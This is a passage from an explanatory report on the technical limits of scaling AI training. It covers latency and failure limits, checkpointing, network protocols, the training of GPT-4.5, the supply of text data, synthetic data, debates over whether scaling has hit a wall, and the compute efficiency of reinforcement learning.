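Grok 4 used about a fortieth of the compute at the efficient limit. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that limit in late 2027 and the latency wall in early 2032. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the study, similarly put the efficient limit about three years after 2024. The run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would use ten times the compute at the efficient limit, so it would need better technology or a great many extra chips.

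Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. Because the formula squares the length of the run, a six-month run can be four times as large as a three-month run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates are accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. They also assume that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly among experts, which makes the estimates optimistic.

The efficient limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if any number of H100s could communicate as quickly as those within one server, and to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP if all delays were also ten times shorter. Since the study, Nvidia has increased the number of chips linked at that speed from eight to 72 in its GB200 systems, on which OpenAI trains frontier models.

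Larger batches would help more. A run at the efficient limit would use about 260 trillion tokens. *Power Lines* gives a fit that implies a critical batch size of about 135 million tokens for such a run, over 30 times the 4 million that the simple calculation assumes. This change alone would raise both limits about a thousandfold, but the model would probably also have about 300 layers instead of 100, which reduces the gain to about 125-fold. The fit comes from a model tens of thousands of times smaller, so the exact figure is unreliable, but 4 million tokens looks much too low. If batch size grows even faster, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported, the simulation gives an efficient limit of 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic.

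Developers may run out of money before these limits matter, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. The efficient limit is better read as the point where 2024 methods stop working well, and several known changes would move it.

### Failures

Meta's Llama training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused nearly four fifths of them. Overall, the run had about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and one on a million chips every three minutes.

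Developers protect a run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, they restart from the latest one. Saving often takes time, and saving rarely means repeating more work:

share of time lost = save time / interval + interval / (2 × time between failures)

A training run loses the least time to saves and failures when the interval between saves is √(2 × save time × time between failures). The fraction of time lost is then √(2 × save time / time between failures). If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the run loses about 11% of its time. With a failure every half hour it loses 26%, and with one every three minutes it makes hardly any progress.

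The loss depends on the ratio of the time it takes to save a checkpoint to the time between failures. A million-chip cluster that saved a checkpoint in one second would again lose only 11%. Epoch AI argues that developers can save quickly enough by keeping checkpoints in the chips' own memory instead of sending them to central storage, and that this would allow training on clusters of more than a million chips.

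The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart. Developers can keep spare servers ready to replace broken ones, but when failures come every few minutes, even a short stop for each is too long. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a system that drops a failed group of chips and continues with the rest within tens of seconds, at about 97% of full speed. Waiting for replacement machines used to take ten minutes or more. Hardware failures interrupted the training run several times an hour, but the chips still spent about 93% of the time computing.

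The network needs its own protection against failures. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that a single failed link or switch used to crash a training job, or stall it for many seconds while the network found new routes. OpenAI spent two years working with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia to develop a replacement protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC).

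Older protocols send each transfer along one path through the network, while MRC spreads it over hundreds of paths. When a packet goes missing, the sender stops using that path and resends the packet on another within tens of microseconds.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster redesigned around the protocol. The design splits each chip's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections, each leading into its own parallel network. The same switches can then connect about 131,000 chips in two layers, while the usual three-layer design reaches about 65,000. The two-layer design needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as the three-layer one. If a link between two switches fails, a server loses 0.4% of its capacity instead of 3%.

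In one large run, several network links cut out briefly every minute, but OpenAI reports no measurable effect on training. During another, operators rebooted four switches without warning the team in charge of the job. The companies are describing their own product, but these accounts come from real runs, one of which used 75,000 chips. MVAPICH's *MRC & MSCCL++*, a set of conference slides from 2026, mentions single jobs with more than 100,000 chips.

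A damaged chip may also return a wrong number without reporting an error or stopping the job, which engineers call silent data corruption. One bad number can spread to every copy of the model the next time the copies exchange gradients. Meta traced six of its 419 interruptions to such corruption. Google's engineers used to need many hours to find the chip responsible, and then had to repeat all the steps it might have spoiled. For Gemini 2.5, they had the system immediately repeat any suspicious step and compare the results chip by chip. It repeated about one step in 400, and 6% of the repeated steps involved real corruption. The engineers could usually remove the faulty chip within minutes.

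Training can become unstable even when all the hardware works. In a loss spike, the model's error suddenly jumps, and sometimes it never recovers. Google had about 20 spikes while training PaLM, its largest model of 2022. Each time, engineers restarted training from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no trouble when the engineers used them at a different point in training, so the spikes came from the combination of particular batches and the model's state at the time, not from bad text.

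Newer methods have made spikes much rarer. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks in training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike, after changing the training method to keep certain internal values from growing too large.

### What broke when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was meant to be a tenfold step up from GPT-4. That April, three of the people who built it discussed the project in a video. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of their conversation, the project began about two years before the release. The team spent a year preparing for training, with several large trial runs. The project eventually took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort.

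No single cluster was big enough for the training run, so OpenAI spread it over several, which meant changing how it stored and updated the model's state. The chips were also new, and failure rates were high early in the run but dropped considerably as engineers learned what was going wrong. The team had started with many known problems unsolved because fixing them all first would have delayed the run too long.

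*GPT-4.5*, Glenn Lockwood's page of notes on the video, quotes the team as saying that the estimated time to finish training started at about two years. The estimate fell during the run as engineers fixed problems and made improvements, some of which helped more than expected.

One fault was especially hard to find. It crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough to ignore, and there were several other problems that seemed unrelated. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the software library on which most AI programs are built, and fixing one line made all the problems disappear. OpenAI had written its own code for most operations and used PyTorch's only for minor ones, which led it to a part of the library that few people use. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI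 opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug also produced wrong results without any warning.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the run was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". For the next tenfold step, he wanted a system that tolerates faults without human attention and a network that keeps running by itself. Thirteen months later, OpenAI published MRC, and Tootoonchian co-wrote the paper about it. Lockwood points out that a better network doesn't help with failed chips or corrupted memory. Google's methods for Gemini 2.5 handle those problems, so developers have now built and used each part of what Tootoonchian wanted, though no one has disclosed a system that combines them.

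### Training across several sites

Of the four ways to split the work, data parallelism suits long distances best, because the copies exchange results only once per step. If Meta had trained Llama at two sites, each would have had to send the other 405 billion numbers every six seconds, or a little over a terabit per second with 16-bit numbers. One pair of optical fibres can carry more than that. Over 1,000 kilometres the signal takes about 5 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters in a six-second step.

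Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way, using several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, all working in lockstep. Google's figure of 93% of time spent computing therefore includes training across sites. This makes splitting a run across sites a practical alternative for a developer who can't get enough electricity in one place.

Developers can also synchronize the sites less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites exchange and average their changes, which cuts the traffic between them by the same factor. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, and the chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. That run used less than a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model, so it doesn't show that the method works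 at the largest scale.

However, a 2025 Google study of models with up to 10 billion parameters found that the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training narrows or reverses as models grow, and that DiLoCo works best with larger batches. If these results hold for larger models, DiLoCo would ease the limit that the critical batch size sets.

OpenAI's team expects to need something similar. They thought a training run on 10 million chips would happen one day but would be only "semi-synchronous", with some parts of the system working independently of the rest.

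### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Developers can get more work out of the same chips by storing numbers less precisely. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles both a chip's arithmetic speed and the rate at which numbers move. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, doubling both speeds quadruples the largest efficient run, because the smallest useful piece of work stays the same size while each chip completes twice as many in the same time.

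Rounding errors can build up, and very small gradients can round to zero. Engineers avoid this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that the few available values cover the range the block needs. They also compute long sums at higher precision and keep the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training DeepSeek-V3. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. In 2025 Nvidia used 4-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. For most of the run, the model's loss was about 1% higher than that of an 8-bit version, and by the end it was about 1.5% higher. Both models scored about 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

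By the Chinchilla formula, a 1.5% increase from Chinchilla's own loss of 1.94 is equivalent to losing about half of the training compute. That would cancel most of the gain from hardware that runs 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's model has a different design and was trained on different data, but it suggests that the savings from lower precision are running out. Going from 16 to 8 bits barely increased the loss, and fewer than 4 bits can represent only a few distinct values.

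### Comparison with a new process node

Chipmakers have a similar problem when they start a new process node. Many defects appear only when a factory runs the complete process on whole wafers, and at first few of the chips work. Engineers find the causes one by one, and the share of working chips rises. Failure rates during GPT-4.5's training fell in much the same way. OpenAI also retained what it learned. By the end of the project, it could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people than the original training had needed.

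Changing too much at once caused trouble in both industries. Intel introduced several new techniques together in its 10 nm process, which arrived years late. OpenAI combined new chips, several clusters and a new way of managing the model's state in one run. OpenAI reduced the risk by testing changes in trial runs first, much as Intel's tick-tock schedule had separated new chip designs from new manufacturing processes.

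AI developers can correct a fault in the middle of a training run and continue from a checkpoint, whereas a chipmaker has to throw defective chips away. But a chipmaker processes thousands of wafers and learns from each, while an AI developer may do only one run at full scale before moving on to a larger one.

GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4. If it used ten times as much compute, as planned, OpenAI's training compute grew about 3.3-fold a year over that period, below the fivefold trend. Five months later xAI released Grok 4, which used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, some of it for RL. Measured from GPT-4, that is fourfold growth a year. A competitor made up part of the delay, as TSMC did when Intel fell behind.

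## Text data and the returns to larger pretraining

A bigger cluster improves pretraining much less if the developer has no more text to train on. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25, of which 0.16 came from the limited amount of training data. With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a developer could train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, which by the Chinchilla formula would halve the reducible loss. Training a model 100 times larger on the original text would reduce it by only about a quarter. Without more text, no model of any size could reduce it by more than about a third, because the 0.16 would remain.

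At 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, a run needs this much text:

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens at five times the usual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 3 trillion | 58 trillion | 130 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 9 trillion | 180 trillion | 410 trillion |
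| 2 × 10²⁹ (Epoch AI's run for 2030) | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1,800 trillion |

The last column covers developers who train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. The table's figures are for runs that use all their compute for pretraining. A run that uses half for RL needs about 30% less text.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much public human text exists. It multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the plain text on an average page. This gives 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Filtering experiments suggest that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, which leaves around 100 trillion tokens. Because models can learn from the same text more than once, the paper multiplies this by three to five, giving an effective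 stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The median estimate is 2028, when such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training at five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters would bring that date forward by a year.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore use little more than half of the good public text, with no repetition. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use all of it about twice, or four times at the higher ratio. The run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need twice the effective stock.

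The few figures developers have published since then fit the forecast. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion, some of them synthetic, for Qwen3 in 2025. The leading American developers no longer say how much text they use. Stanford's 2026 AI Index still gives 2026 to 2032 as the range for when text data will run out, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

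New writing won't close the gap, because the stock of web text grows by at most about 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate privacy, and no single company has access to them all. Using all that text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

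The shortage of text may also matter less than the lack of other kinds of data. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, argues that existing datasets barely cover most economically important skills. He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting such data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho has a financial interest in that forecast, but the web clearly contains far more finished documents than records of how people produced them.

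### Reading the same text again

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. They fitted this formula:

effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−repeats / r)))

Here r is a constant of about 15, and repeats are the passes after the first. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of new text, so the first few repeats are almost as useful as new text. Sixteen passes are worth fewer than 11, and the total never exceeds about 16, however many passes are made.

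The formula has a flaw that matters at high repetition. It implies that more passes never hurt, whereas real models eventually memorise the training text and get worse at predicting anything else. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports this both for ordinary pretraining and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that each extra pass does more damage than the last. They add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest form is:

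penalty = constant × repeats × parameters / unique tokens

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the most detailed version of their formula against Chinchilla's and Muennighoff's. They used each formula to set the model size and number of passes through the data, given 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes. Muennighoff's gave 950 million and seven, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion and three. They trained all three models, and the largest did best, with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 using Muennighoff's formula and 20.4 using Chinchilla's.

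This penalty is much smaller for frontier models. The winning model had more than four parameters per unique token. A 10²⁸ FLOP run on 100 trillion tokens would have about 0.09 parameters per unique token, so by the simple formula the penalty for each repeat would be about a fiftieth as large. The 2024 forecast's threefold to fivefold allowance for repetition therefore still looks reasonable.

Repetition also makes it harder to plan a large training run. Developers usually choose their mix of sources by testing different mixes on small models. A small model may train on only part of a scarce source, such as mathematics textbooks, while the full run repeats it many times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that the mix that performs best in the small test can be wrong for the full run.

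### Spending more compute on the same text

If compute keeps growing and the supply of text doesn't, developers can use methods that would once have been wasteful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard methods, the loss got no lower than 3.75, and both more passes over the data and larger models eventually made it worse.

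Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard method would need 5.2 times as much text to match that. Running several models takes more compute than running one, but a single small model trained on the output of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

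Later work found smaller gains of the same kind. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random words in the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also explain an earlier claim that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, get much more out of limited text. In their test, the diffusion model at first had a lower loss than the next-word model, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the next-word model.

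The fivefold gain is probably out of reach for frontier developers this decade. Kim and colleagues' best measured result was a 3.75-fold saving in text. They trained five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and each model went through the text about 16 times. That takes about 10,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla ratio gives for 200 million tokens. For 100 trillion tokens the ratio gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI's run for 2030 would have only about 70 times that. Developers will be able to use the methods that need less compute, such as stronger weight decay, long before they have enough compute for the rest.

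### Filtering and rephrasing

Better filtering raises the quality of text but leaves less of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did best when trained on the top 10% of a raw web collection. They expect only modest gains from better data selection, comparable in one study to having 20% more data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture, crediting data quality and later training with enabling the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Think to match Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth of the parameters. Matching a leading model on some benchmarks is much easier than setting a new record, though, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of later training.

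Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rephrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia, and mixed these versions with the originals. With 32 versions of each page, the loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much real text. More versions would have added little. Joining all versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting the original into parts and inserting an explanation of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

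Some of this gain may come from knowledge transferred from the rewriting model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, to a student trained on 200 million tokens. The team gives reasons to think this is not the whole explanation, but a frontier developer has no larger model to use as a teacher. The AI Index concludes that synthetic text is still not replacing real text in pretraining.

If these results held at frontier scale, we could easily calculate how much extra time they would provide. When compute grows fivefold a year, training needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year.

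| Method | Worth this many times the text | Delays the shortage by |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding words in the input | 1.3 | 4 months |
| Rephrasing | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Rephrasing with added explanations | 1.8 | 9 months |
| Strong weight decay (estimated limit) | 2.3 | 1 year |
| Weight decay and averaging (estimated limit) | 5.2 | 2 years |

Some of the gains combine; for example, rephrasing still helps when several models are averaged. But all the experiments used tiny datasets, mostly 200 million tokens, about 1/78,000 of what Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Kim and colleagues' 2025 study found similar savings at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

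### Model collapse

Rewriting works partly because the training data still includes real documents. Without them, models can degrade from one generation to the next, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

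A bell curve illustrates the cause. Suppose someone fits a curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from it, fits another curve to those, and so on. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the standard formula underestimates the variance by 1% on average each time. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original. Language models lose rare facts and unusual phrasings in a similar way.

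The result depends on throwing away the old data each time. When Shumailov's team kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that if researchers keep all the earlier data and add the synthetic text to it, the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, a model trained on a mix of real text and another model's output outperformed that other model, which was the same size.

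Collapse is also less of a danger when something outside the model checks the output. A program can run generated code or verify a proof, and developers can then discard the failures. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that models can produce unlimited text but there is far too little independent evidence about which of it is true. They suggest getting such evidence from commercial trading platforms, which can confirm that a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, and offer no experiments showing that models trained this way do better. But their diagnosis fits the record, since synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check.

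### Pictures and video

Villalobos and colleagues put the world's online images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of text and its video at 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the indexed web would roughly quadruple the raw stock. At current growth in compute, the extra data would last less than two years, and only if models learn as much from a token of video as from a token of text. The research they cite found that training on text helps models learn from other media and vice versa, but a model learns much less about law or chemistry from a typical hour of video than from a textbook. Scientific data such as genome sequences is far more plentiful, but its value for general ability is even less clear.

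### Whether scaling has hit a wall

People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean that loss no longer falls as the scaling law predicts, that each improvement costs more than the last, or that models have stopped getting more capable. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Even if the Chinchilla scaling law holds perfectly, further improvement gets more expensive. By the law's constants, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25, the first tenfold step removes 0.074, the second 0.052 and the third 0.036. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and removes 30% less, so at constant prices the improvement per dollar falls 14-fold with each step. This doesn't settle whether capability keeps rising, since Chinchilla and Gopher had similar losses but quite different exam scores.

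GPT-4.5 clearly improved on GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, though it is the most commonly cited evidence that larger pretraining has hit a wall. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 71% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% against 9% on a mathematics competition. But Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that the model, then known as Orion, had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations. At its release, developers paid 15 to 30 times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o, while o3-mini, a far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. Within two months of the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

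GPT-4.5 shows that larger pretraining had come to improve models less per dollar than RL, and OpenAI adjusted its training in response. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. Epoch thought this was because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by expanding post-training, and it expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. Intel made a similar choice in 2004 when it turned from faster clocks to extra cores, but it had no affordable way to return to raising clock speeds, whereas OpenAI could still build a larger model whenever the cost was acceptable.

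In their April 2025 conversation, GPT-4.5's developers said that they were now short of some kinds of text data rather than compute, and that further progress would need methods for learning more from the same amount of data.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start his own company, dates the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models alone will never produce human-level AI. He has founded a company to build models that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract representation of the world.

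Sara Hooker makes a different case in her 2026 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". According to *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (News Anyway, 2026), which Anthropic's Claude wrote, her main example is that Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with about 22 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence against scaling in general, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B still took only about a fifth of the compute to train, so much of the difference came from better data and methods.

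Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind the November 2026 report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel thinks scaling is running short of new high-quality data and frontier compute costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that if it continues, the next five will be just as surprising.

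Transformer, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and post-training, and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Google did not disclose how much compute or text it had used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Both the ECI and METR's time horizon kept rising after GPT-4.5, but they combine the effects of pretraining, RL and longer reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the return on pretraining alone.

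They do refute the claim, common in late 2024 and early 2025, that models had stopped getting more capable. Gemini 3 also counts against the stronger claim that pretraining could yield no further gains, although the evidence is mostly one developer's statements. No published result shows a frontier model's loss departing from its scaling law, but developers now rarely publish their losses, so a departure could go unnoticed.

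Later results have not made the arguments about cost or data obsolete. The critics could also be right that the gains are narrow. The Decoder reports that Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks newer models keep improving at programming and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He gives this view only about a 40% chance of being right. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, and rising scores on current benchmarks can't settle it because those benchmarks weren't built to measure that.

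## Reinforcement learning: environments, graders and long runs

With RL, OpenAI's cheap o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 in science and mathematics. RL also eases the shortage of text, because the model generates its own training material by attempting tasks. But the developer needs a supply of tasks, a way to grade the attempts, and enough computing power for a huge number of attempts, each of which teaches the model very little.

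### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. One step of their standard set-up goes like this:

1. The training software draws 48 problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
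2. A grading program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a 1 or a 0.
3. The software subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If four of them are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt ends up with 0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.
4. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in the attempts with positive scores become more likely, and tokens in the others less likely.

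If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so only problems that it solves some of the time are useful. An attempt's score also applies equally to every token in it, whether the token was part of the key idea or of a pointless detour. The difference between good ideas and detours shows up only over many attempts, because good ideas appear more often in the right ones.

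### How little a grade reveals

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. If the model passes a task once in a hundred attempts, each grade carries an average of 0.08 bits.

A full-length attempt in this set-up has 14,336 tokens. In pretraining, the model would have predicted each of those tokens and learned from the real text. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token, that much text carries about 40,000 bits. Much of this is randomness that no model could predict, but about 5,000 bits are reducible. RL also takes more operations per token, roughly two per parameter to write the attempt and then the usual six to learn from it. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as pretraining does.

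Longer tasks yield fewer grades per token. An attempt at a large programming job may take a million tokens and receive only one grade.

Some bits improve a model much more than others, though. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the first openly available reasoning models, with RL that took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The model's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to 71%. Pretraining had probably given the model most of the knowledge it needed, so RL only had to make good reasoning more likely.

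### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted a formula that would predict the result of a long RL run from its early part, as scaling laws do for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 systems, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that the pass rate on problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

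R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For ScaleRL, the paper's best method, B was about 2. With that value, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

In the study's longest run, the pass rate up to 100,000 chip-hours followed a curve fitted to the first 50,000. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the pass rate's ceiling varied by about 0.02.

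Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it:

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| A better rule for turning scores into updates | Much higher | |
| 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
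| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute |
| Writing attempts and training at the same time | About the same | Much faster |
| How to average and rescale the scores | About the same | Slightly faster |

The division is not exact. The first two changes raised the ceiling of a basic method, but when Khatri and colleagues removed either one from ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model reached nearly the same ceiling. The table also shows that small batches and short attempts perform better at first but worse later, so a developer who chooses methods based on short experiments may pick one with a low ceiling.

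The ceiling applies only to one model and one set of problems, so it doesn't show how far RL can go in general. The longest run was also small. Meta used about 200 times as many chip-hours in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, though on slower chips.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly and reliably predicted mathematics scores up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions for programming and planning were less accurate. The plateau appears only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford.

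The two formulas are hard to distinguish over a single doubling of compute. If an S-curve with B at 2 and a straight line have the same slope at the midpoint, one doubling from there brings the S-curve to 80% of the possible gain and the line to 85%. A second doubling brings the S-curve to 94% and the line to 119%, which is above the ceiling. Frontier developers have been increasing RL compute tenfold at a time, so they can't use these fits to predict whether the next increase will bring a large gain or almost none.

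### The one-time gain from a small start

Ord argues that RL scales badly and that its early gains took little compute only because developers had been using so little RL. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute. Ord infers that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same improvement, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

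At first these increases cost very little, because RL was such a small part of training:

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests that the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Once a developer reaches that point, scaling RL further costs nearly as much as scaling any other way. Chip designers reached a similar point around 1975, when they had used up most of the gains from what Moore called cleverness.

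OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and seven months later released o3, which was trained with more than ten times as much RL compute. If RL compute can now grow only as fast as total training compute, about fivefold a year, the next tenfold increase would take about 17 months.

Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. This estimate is much less certain because it combines his reading of the o1 charts with a separate estimate that 100 times the training compute has about the same effect as 1,000 times the inference compute. That separate estimate comes partly from a study of programs that play board games.

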